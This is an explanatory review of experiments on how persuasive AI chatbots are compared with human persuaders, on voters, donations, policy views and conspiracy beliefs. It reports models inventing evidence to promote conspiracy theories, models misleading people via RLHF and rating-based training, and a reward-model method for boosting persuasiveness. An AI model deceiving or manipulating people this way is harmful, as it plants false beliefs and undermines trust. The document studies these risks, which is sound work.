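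Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers than for right ones. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, and 35.4% when a human did. For right answers the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%, but there was much less room to improve on the humans there. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers learned that the AI was unreliable. If so, some of Claude's advantage depends on not having misled the same person before.

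People also have little attachment to a trivia answer, since it isn't part of their identity and changing it wouldn't dismay their friends.

### Voters and campaign videos

Preferences between candidates are much more settled. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited people before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and that about six minutes with the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports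 that participants in all three countries moved towards their less preferred candidate.

A shift of 3.9 points is small compared with the effects on policy questions, and few people would switch candidates because of it. It is still striking for a presidential race, because campaign contact shortly before a general election has almost no measurable effect. Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning could have made them more guarded and reduced the effect, but it could also have deterred people who dislike the idea, leaving a group more receptive than the electorate.

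Lin and colleagues say their effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, but they took the advertisement figures from earlier research. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, argue that people and settings differ too much between studies for such a comparison to be reliable. They tested a human advocate and several AI models in the same experiment, with 12,988 participants, in August 2025.

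One of the study's two issues was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a video on an unrelated subject. Others spent 30 to 60 seconds watching a human advocate argue for the policy, and the rest discussed it with one of four chatbots. Compared with the unrelated video, the advocate raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The increase ranged from 18.8 points with Grok 4 to 22.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.

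Chen and colleagues' other issue was a higher minimum wage, which the persuaders argued against. A technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. It is less trustworthy than the immigration result because the adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

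The advocate in the video had a minute at most and could not respond to viewers. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while a speaker says perhaps 150 words in a minute. The experiment is therefore good evidence that talking to a chatbot moves people more than watching an advertisement does, but very weak evidence that a chatbot is better than a human at conversation. A campaign deciding where to spend its money may care only about the first comparison.

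### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who were unusually good at persuasion and gave them the same task as the AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The 295 human persuaders belonged to five classes, and the first three experiments compared these classes with the AI. The table shows the AI's lead, which is its persuasive effect minus that of the humans, in percentage points of agreement.

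| Class of persuader | Number | Experience and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | No selection for skill | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World-championship debating, then about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | As above, plus a coaching tool | 4.1 |
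| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The 4.6 figure for the uncoached debaters is the pooled estimate. They trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment.

The experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000 and could choose their issues and research them in advance. Debaters practised on real persuadees for about an hour and a half in all, to get used to the software and to how paid participants respond. Canvassers earned £140 an hour on top of the prizes and received the list of issues a week ahead. The experts did not learn from this preparation which of their arguments had worked. The selected laypeople learned only whether they had reached the next round of the tournament, and the debaters got no feedback on their persuasiveness before the coaching stage.

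The AI persuaders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6), though not every experiment used all of them. In the three policy experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best in earlier research. But Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was less persuasive with the same prompt than with a plain request to persuade, so the AI persuaders may not have been at their best either.

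Despite ten thousand conversations' worth of experience, the canvassers moved agreement by 6.9 points, only about two points more than people with no training. Perhaps a career in fundraising teaches little about arguing over public policy. Or perhaps skill makes little difference when people have only a quarter of an hour to type to a stranger. The second explanation would make the experts a less demanding benchmark than their credentials suggest.

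No individual human exceeded the AI estimate, which was 13.9 points in the first two experiments. But the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person's ability precisely, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much ability varied within each class. For the uncoached debaters, the estimated variation was zero. To be cautious, the researchers replaced it with the average across classes, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On that assumption, a debater two standard deviations above the mean would be only 1.4 points more persuasive than the average debater and would remain well behind the AI. But an estimate of zero means that the researchers could not tell the debaters apart from these data, and a few outstanding persuaders could be hard to spot in so few conversations. The AI estimate is also an average over thousands of conversations,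 which makes it hard for a single person to beat, although it is lowered by the inclusion of models weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which consistently did best.

### Whether the format favours the AI

The software slowed the human persuaders down. It blocked copying and pasting, so that nobody could paste in text from a chatbot, and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. Elite debaters took an average of 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second.

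Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a human campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs could have replied faster and at greater length. The debaters' slower, shorter replies probably matter a good deal, because an AI held to the same speed and message length did no better than the coached debaters. The objection that the experiment measured typing has little force for predicting what AI will do in text, since real chatbots have the same speed advantage over people.

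Humans don't seem to have been less persuasive than AI because they tried to match it fact for fact. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built around information, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

Canvassers and debaters normally speak to people, but in a text window they could not use their voice, face or bearing. Whether these would have closed the gap is unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Those findings make it less likely that speaking would have given the canvassers and debaters a large advantage, but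 neither experiment tested champion debaters in person.

Linch ranks persuaders in tiers and places "peak human" ability, such as Bill Clinton's in face-to-face political discussion or Henry Kissinger's in diplomacy, well above that of a typical professional. Nobody at that level took part in these experiments, and neither did the experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians who Hackenburg and colleagues say might do better. The persuaders and persuadees were strangers, so the results don't show how persuasive a doctor would be when messaging a patient, or a friend when messaging a friend. The claim that AI out-persuades expert humans holds for the experts tested, in a medium that few of them had mastered.

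The persuadees were paid volunteers from Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants. They earned about £12 an hour and many took part several times, so they may have been more patient with a long message than most people. But AI's lead held in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. About 5% of people in the policy experiments left after meeting their partner but before giving a final rating. In the first two experiments, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups, but AI kept its lead even when the researchers adjusted for this using assumptions chosen to count against it. These checks make it unlikely that AI outperformed humans only because of who took part, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be among people who would never agree to such a conversation.

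### What coaching changed

If the debaters lost because they didn't know what worked, instruction should have helped. In the second experiment, a coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations.

The coached debaters trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 for debaters in the first experiment. The improvement was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, but the data are also consistent with a modest real benefit. Their messages hardly changed in form, averaging 59 words, five more than before, and taking 15 seconds longer to write.

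This result is plausible if the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much it can say. A debater can study an excellent 300-word reply and still be unable to produce one before the person they are trying to persuade loses interest. The result is weaker evidence about human learning in general, because a few sessions with a new tool are little training for people who spent years becoming good at something else. Nobody has tested what a year of practice with measured results would do.

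### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a rating without spending anything and earlier work had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always go together. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation concretely achieves. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

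Compared with a control group that talked about something neutral, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. A percentage point of the bonus is a penny, so the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1 pence). The interval for the canvassers' own effect is wide, from 1.5 to 11.6 points, so the true ratio could be well above or below the popular summary that AI was "three times as effective".

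The AI's lead came mainly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser. Since nobody could give more than £1, those additional donors account for at most 6 pence of the 15-pence lead. The rest came from people who would have given something anyway and gave more. Among donors, the average gift was about 13 pence higher with the AI.

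Donations are better evidence of influence than opinion ratings, because people gave up money they could have kept. But the sum was small, and they had only just received it. AppcoUK's past donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. Persuading someone to give that much, or to sign up for a monthly payment, might require trust that a canvasser can build at the door but an AI can't build through chat. The AI also had a strategy already shown to be effective at getting people to act, while the canvassers used their own methods from a different setting. Canvassers with the same briefing might have done better.

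The people being persuaded rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers thought might drive giving, from stirring emotion to explaining what the money would do. Such uniform ratings are hard to interpret because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, someone who has just given away most of a bonus may look back and find everything about the conversation convincing.

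### From a lead over humans to most people

The AI converted 48% of initial opponents, while the classes of human persuader each converted between 24% and 34%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the difference between AI and humans at 16.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1).

The 48% overstates the AI's effect because it includes people who would have crossed the midpoint anyway. If someone's ratings of a proposal vary around 45 from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 8 points, they will land above 50 about a quarter of the time. The AI's net effect is the 48% minus the share of initial opponents in the control group who ended up as supporters. If that share were 10%, the net effect would be 38 percentage points.

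Even the least effective human persuaders moved people in the intended direction on average, so the rate without persuasion is very probably below their 24%. The AI's own contribution should then be between 24 and 48 percentage points. If half of a population opposes a proposal, that means 12 to 24 more supporters per hundred people. Chen and colleagues measured increases of 13.6 and 20.3 points, which fall within this range, although their issues and participants were different.

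An effect of this size can turn an even split into a clear majority. If 50% of people support a proposal at the start and 48% of the rest are persuaded, 74% support it at the end, provided that no original supporters change their minds. If "most people" means any majority, including those who already agreed, current models can already get most people to support some proposals, at least for a few minutes. Most of the average shift had faded when the researchers asked again months later.

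The same reasoning fails for unpopular views, because their opponents start further from the midpoint. Suppose again that initial agreement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a conversation raises everyone's rating by 14. If the average starts at 45, about 45% of opponents become supporters, and support for the proposal ends at 67%. If the average starts at 20, an equally skilled persuader converts only about 16% of opponents, and support ends at 21%.

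Hackenburg and colleagues used ten British policy proposals, which can't show how the effect behaves at that distance. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a much broader test from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Its 707 political issues make it unlikely that AI persuasion works only on a few convenient subjects, but most positions on such issues are ones that some reasonable people already hold.

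## Experiments on false, conspiratorial and extreme views

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than policy proposals of whether AI could convince people of almost any view. Psychologists have long considered belief in them especially resistant to evidence. The usual explanation is that the theories meet needs, such as feeling in control or special, so facts alone should not change believers' minds.

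### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could weaken Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory they already held. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it above 50. The model received the description and the rating, and argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the same model about a neutral topic. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

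In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more, or about 20% of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers found no measurable rebound when they asked again after ten days and two months.

The published analysis contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, that the paper and its published code applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the article. The effect is still about 20% and still lasts two months. Brendan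 Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

In these conversations, most of the evidence supported the AI's position. The results may therefore show only that believers respond to good evidence that addresses their particular reasons. A super-persuader would also have to succeed when the evidence is against its position.

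### Arguing for and against the same theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true.

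The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the AI's supporting claims that the fact-checker rated false.

| AI persuader | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
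| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The AI was not consistently better at arguing against the conspiracy theories than for them, unless it had to be accurate. In the first experiment, the shifts towards and away from the theories differed by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). Among the newer models, Claude moved people further towards the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the reverse. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version also tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

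The experiments had no control group because people in earlier control groups had barely changed their ratings. This is a minor weakness, since any drift that affected both groups alike would not change the difference between them. In the first experiment, the two groups moved almost 26 points apart. The reason the newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o is less clear. They wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o, but their participants were also about ten years younger on average than those in the first two experiments.

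Debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the group where the AI promoted the theory. The scale explains some of this difference, because people started at 55 on average and had less room to rise than to fall. If starting ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 11 points, as the reported effects imply, about two-thirds of people could have risen by 40 points and nine-tenths could have fallen that far. That is not enough to explain a ratio of more than two to one, so the truth may have some advantage in producing very large changes of mind.

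Corrections more than reversed the rise in belief. People in the promotion group read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to another AI that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was initially unsure whether the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, with a belief rating of 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

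Those conditions are close to ideal for a correction. Outside an experiment, a deceiver doesn't announce the deception afterwards, and anyone trying to correct it rarely has a transcript. Swings as large as this participant's also suggest that some people held their opinions very weakly at every stage.

In the third experiment, an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the promotion effect by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Roughly half of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but did not do so. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. The rest of the reduction came from the remaining conversations, in which the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's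 effect.

Even so, the AI could mislead people with a one-sided choice of mostly true facts. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the promotional conversations still raised belief by about 11 points.

GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as the other newer models, but it attempted to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 63% and explicitly declined in 16%. People assigned to hear it argue for their theory ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Claude, Gemini and Grok attempted to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. A developer can therefore prevent most of this effect, but most of the developers in the experiment had not. A safeguard in one company's model also would not stop someone who uses another model or, as in the first experiment, a version with its safeguards removed.

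The fourth experiment also asked people to write a mock social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, a rise that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say publicly, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If the same is true of real posts, false beliefs that an AI creates in private would spread more slowly than the changes in belief suggest.

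### Whether listeners notice falsehoods

In the policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly the persuadee felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Differences in inaccuracy therefore explained about a quarter of one per cent of the differences in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were associated as strongly as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly with persuasive effect. These results are especially worrying because training a model to persuade can make it less accurate.

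These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to lie. The models that made more false claims may have been more persuasive for other reasons. But the conspiracy experiments randomly varied the AI's instructions, and participants were no better at resisting persuasion. In the first two experiments, they even rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked them. Across all four experiments, a combined rating slightly favoured the debunking AI, so falsehood does not reliably make a persuader more likeable.

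Experience with an AI doesn't help people much if they never learn whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

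Jones and colleagues did find an advantage for the truth when participants were already very confident in their answers. That makes sense, because someone who knows a subject well can check a bad argument against what they know. In quiz experiments with Claude and DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders depended on the model when arguing for right answers, but not when arguing for wrong ones.

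Arguing for a true conclusion could be easier because listeners notice falsehoods, or because anyone who sticks to the facts soon runs out of arguments for a false one. The evidence counts against undecided listeners noticing falsehoods. The effect of the accuracy instruction is fairly good evidence that honest persuaders run short of arguments, but this limits only persuaders that have to be honest. It also matters less in policy debates, where true and relevant facts usually support both sides.

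### Which views researchers have tested

The views covered by the definition differ greatly in how firmly people hold them and why. Researchers have tested persuasion most thoroughly on uncertain facts, where people readily change their minds even when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran debunking conversations with an AI within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about the events fell by about 7 points relative to a control group, roughly half the drop for older theories. So little was known about Trump's attacker that the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution. The effect did not reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats.

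Experiments also cover policy preferences well, and people who initially disagree don't seem to resist AI more than they resist human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and by 3.7 points among people three-quarters of the way up. The difference may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

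There is less evidence on moral convictions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which people deferred to an AI's moral advice, though not blindly. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models with a built-in moral outlook can change people's own. Such changes probably depend on how emotional the judgement is. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compares two versions of the trolley dilemma. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and in the other the bystander has to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. The study predicts that people will accept an AI's counterarguments more readily in the diversion case, because pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional reaction. However, a reaction to a hypothetical dilemma, even a strong one,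 is different from a conviction that someone has lived by for years, such as pacifism.

Some political beliefs are closely tied to identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. An AI that fact-checked each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it, and those with the strongest beliefs changed most. Arguments adapted to the person's values worked no better than arguments adapted to the information they had given. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found a lasting drop in such beliefs and warmer attitudes towards Jews. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

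Neither study tried to change the identity itself. The Republicans could give up a claim about ballots and remain Republicans, whereas someone who leaves a religion may also lose friends, family and a place in the community. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examines how models answer people considering a change of faith. In a sample of 28 answers, the models often suggested small steps, such as reading a sacred text or attending a service, and presented the change as consistent with the person's existing values. Those are plausible ways to persuade someone, but the study did not measure whether anyone's faith changed.

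None of these experiments tried to convince people of a claim that contradicts their daily experience, such as that their home town has no roads. In the reasoning experiments of Jones and colleagues, the AI struggled to defend some false answers without contradicting itself. Claims that people can disprove by looking out of the window should be much harder to defend, so the idea that AI could convince most people of almost any view is least plausible for these claims.

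### Why the most alarming cases remain untested

The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exempted the 2026 conspiracy experiments from full review. Participants had consented beforehand to a study that might give them inaccurate information, and everyone in the promotion group had to complete the correction before leaving. Costello and colleagues also used mock posts to avoid causing people to publish conspiracy theories.

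These precautions are reasonable for a belief about the Moon landing, because little harm is done if the correction fails with a few people. They would not be enough for an experiment that tried to persuade people to support terrorism, stop taking essential medicine or harm themselves. A single failure could lead to someone's death, and an experiment large enough to measure the effect would probably include some vulnerable people.

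The same rules also prevent a simple test of how long a false belief lasts. Researchers could wait two months after debunking a theory because participants were better informed in the meantime. Waiting two months after promoting a falsehood would leave people deceived just to take a measurement. So although debunking has been found to last, there is no comparable finding for AI-induced false beliefs.

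Researchers can ethically try to reduce extreme views, but such experiments work only if enough participants hold them. The study of Kirk's killing found that debunking had no effect on support for political violence, but average support in the control group was only about 12 on a 100-point scale, which left little room for a reduction. Other tests measure whether a model will argue for an extreme cause, but not whether it would persuade anyone.

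### From undecided people to committed ones

The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories excluded everyone who firmly believed or firmly rejected the theory. This made the comparison between promotion and debunking fair, because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. But it also meant that promotion was not tested on people who firmly reject a theory, whereas earlier experiments did study believers.

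| Participants | AI argues towards the evidence | AI argues against the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided about the theory | 11 to 25 points | 12 to 23 points, when the AI may lie and complies |
| Already believe the theory | 7 to 17 points | No experiment |
| Firmly reject the theory | No change needed | No experiment |

Some findings suggest that commitment to a belief is a smaller obstacle to persuasion than it seems. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their worldview still moved by 5.8 points, although the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4. In the later experiments on undecided people, trust in AI was a better predictor of how far someone moved than most other traits, while political identity and religiosity made no reliable difference.

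Other evidence suggests that deeply committed believers are much harder to persuade. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked believers about their reasons and doubts without arguing against them. Belief fell on average, and by a similar amount when people reflected on their own, but it did not change among the most conspiracy-minded participants. According to the paper, people can agree with a conspiracy theory in a survey without being heavily invested in it. Some of the "believers" in all these experiments may therefore have been closer to undecided than their ratings implied.

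Persuading a firm sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory would be hard both because the listener is committed and because the conclusion is false. Someone who starts at 10 has to rise by more than 40 points to cross the midpoint. In the first 2026 experiment, only 7% of undecided people moved that far towards their theory, or about a tenth of those who had room to. The newer models had larger average effects, but sceptics would presumably resist more than undecided people. These results make it plausible that an AI could talk a small minority of sceptics into a conspiracy theory in one conversation, but they give little reason to expect that it could convince most of them.

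## Experiments on training models to persuade

Most of the models in these experiments were general-purpose products that nobody had trained specifically to persuade. A developer, campaign or government could deliberately train a model to be more persuasive by rewarding it whenever it moves someone's view in the chosen direction. Training could also make a model more persuasive by accident, when a developer rewards something that influence helps to obtain, such as high ratings or long conversations. For example, a model can earn a high rating by giving a good answer or by convincing the rater that a bad answer is good, and training reinforces both because the reward depends only on the rating.

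### Why persuasion suits this kind of training

Barnes points out in *Risks from AI persuasion* that feedback on persuasion is fast as well as plentiful. An attempt to persuade someone succeeds or fails within minutes, whereas a model learning to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was wise. Barnes also expects plenty of demand, from a digital advertising industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and from propagandists who spend tens of billions.

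Belief change is a noisy reward, though. The standard errors in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* imply that people's final ratings typically differed by about 15 points from what their initial ratings would predict, so one person's change of mind is very weak evidence about whether the persuader's replies were good. A researcher would need about 3,500 conversations with each of two persuaders to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between their effects.

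Money is less of an obstacle than this suggests. The 56,283 conversations behind that study's reward model averaged nine minutes each, so they took about 8,400 hours of participants' time, which would cost roughly £100,000 at £12 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford that once. But training changes the model, and people's reactions to its old replies don't reliably predict their reactions to its new ones, so the developer has to keep collecting data. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that having people judge every answer during training would be too expensive. Developers therefore usually rely on a reward model, which inherits the judges' weaknesses.

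Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that chatbot companies get users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and that pleasing users also suits the companies' commercial interests. But a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a reply. People who change their minds about a tax after talking to a chatbot have no reason to report it. Training on ratings, the most plentiful feedback, therefore creates pressure towards persuasion only by accident, and deliberate training still depends on surveys to measure whether people changed their minds.

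Rewarding immediate changes of mind also has a drawback, because it favours changes that last just long enough for someone to record them. In the levers study, less than half of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A developer who wanted lasting changes would have to wait weeks for each reward.

### The levers study

The study's three experiments ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, and *Science* published it in December 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. The software randomly chose which of the 19 models each person talked to, which persuasion strategy was in the model's instructions and whether the model received personal details about the person, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor separately. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the AI. GPT-4o's message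 moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than that.

The researchers report some gains in points and others as percentages of an earlier effect. The often-quoted 51% is the relative increase in a small model's persuasive effect, which rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points on the 0–100 scale. It doesn't mean that the model persuaded 51% of people or that anyone moved by 51 points. The table gives both measures.

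| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 2.1 | 28% |
| Reward model added to companies' finished models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.8 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Instruction to supply information instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
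| Personal details about the persuadee | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times the computing in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| A hundred times the computing (projected) | 10.6 | 3.2 | 30% |

### How the reward model chose replies

At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model, a tuned version of GPT-4o, scored each one, and the software sent the highest-scoring reply. This procedure did not change the persuader itself.

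Training the Llama models to imitate the persuader in the conversations with the largest shifts in opinion added only 0.3 points to their effect, which could easily be chance. A likely reason is that some of those shifts were large because the persuadee was easy to persuade, and imitating the persuader doesn't make the next persuadee more open.

With the reward model's help, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that groups with little computing power could use this method to build a persuasive system without the safeguards of the big commercial models. The danger is real, but the experiment didn't quite demonstrate it, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers tuned through OpenAI's service. The complete system was therefore neither small nor independent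 of a large company. Anyone copying it would need an open reward model and tens of thousands of conversations to train it on.

The gain was much smaller for models that companies had already finished training. The reward model made no detectable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write such similar replies each time that the reward model has little to choose between. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because all the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could switch strategies between turns might do better.

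### Scale, instructions and personal details

The researchers measured a model's scale by the computing used in its initial training, before post-training. To isolate the effect of scale, they gave a group of open models identical post-training. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect (95% credible interval 1.4 to 2.3). The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved people by 1.2 points. The largest, with 405 billion parameters and about 5,000 times as much computing, moved them by 8.7 points.

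Among the models that companies had post-trained with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable effect of scale. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 probably used 5 and 12 times as much computing as GPT-4o, according to outside estimates, yet both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 predecessor, which the researchers believe is the same size. They conclude that post-training matters more than scale. This seems right as a forecast for leading models, because another tenfold increase in computing is very expensive and would add less than two points. But across all the models in the study, scale made the largest difference, and no form of post-training made the smallest models close to as persuasive as the best ones.

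The researchers compared a basic instruction, "be as persuasive as possible", with seven more specific ones. The most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence, which also led it to make the most fact-checkable claims. Letting the model choose among all the strategies worked 1.4 points better than the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the other person's values, did 0.8 points worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens, did 1.5 points worse. Both techniques come from research on human persuaders, and they may have done worse because language models carry them out badly.

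The small effect of personal details is more surprising, because many people have feared that AI would be dangerous mainly because it could tailor arguments to each person. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial rating and written reasons, training models on conversations that included such details, and giving the details to the reward model. Some versions added age, gender, education, party and other characteristics. Personal details increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in any version.

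This is good evidence against the idea that a demographic profile enables a model to change most people's minds on policy questions, but weaker evidence against tailoring in general. People explain what they think as they talk, so a model without the profile could still adapt to them, and the experiment measured only the benefit of having the profile beforehand. The profile's nine facts are also far less than a chatbot might learn about someone over years of daily use.

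To estimate the factors' maximum combined effect, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations would work best. The 500 most promising conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, the averages were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

### The loss of accuracy

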